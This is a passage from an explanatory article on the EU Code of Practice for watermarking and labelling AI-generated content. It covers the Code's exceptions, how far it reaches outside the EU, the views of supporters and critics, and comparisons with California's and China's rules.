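The Code requires signatories to prohibit users from removing metadata, except that providers of free and open-source systems only have to mention in their documentation that keeping it is good practice. The Code also relaxes the rules on protecting signing keys when software runs on the user's own computer and can't store a key securely. This second exception is unavoidable, but it weakens the signature because anyone who extracts the key can sign whatever they like.

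The rules cover companies outside the EU if they offer their system there or if people use its output there, though the guidelines exempt use that the company couldn't have foreseen. Authorities would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office, staff or bank account in the EU, but they have more power over businesses that want European customers. The law can therefore make marking normal among commercial services and help readers recognise AI output from careless users. It can do very little about a propagandist who downloads a model and runs it without a watermark.

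### Supporters and critics

The strongest argument for the law is that it changed what companies do, because no provider now has to fear being the only one that marks its text. The Code also spares companies from justifying their methods separately to the authorities of 27 countries, which helps small firms most. About half of the first 190 signatories were small and recently founded companies.

Critics argue that the law came before the technology was ready. Paul Weiss concludes that the tools are "not yet up to the task", or at least that the Commission has no clear idea what they should be. 凤凰网科技 makes a similar point about the common technical standards, which are unfinished. The complaint is fair for text, but waiting for finished standards would probably also have delayed image marks, which already work well.

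The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026), by contrast, criticised the second draft as too weak. It wanted stronger rules on privacy, on preserving a file's history, on open-weight models and on public reporting. It was worried about privacy in signed metadata because people disagree about what counts as personal data in it and companies would handle it inconsistently. An activist who uses AI to edit footage of a protest could be in danger if the file revealed who she was. The final Code encourages companies to add details about a file's origin, but without privacy-sensitive information. Any such information that a user requests or that is strictly necessary has to comply with data protection law. The request for public reporting had less success, since test results still go only to the authorities.

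Other governments have set different rules. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, which avoids the least reliable marks but doesn't help teachers and editors identify AI-generated text. China requires both visible labels for the public and hidden ones in the file, and it makes platforms check uploads for them. The platform checks are the part most worth copying in Europe. Providers there must now mark nearly every AI-generated picture, and requiring large platforms to read those marks would cost far less than adding them did.
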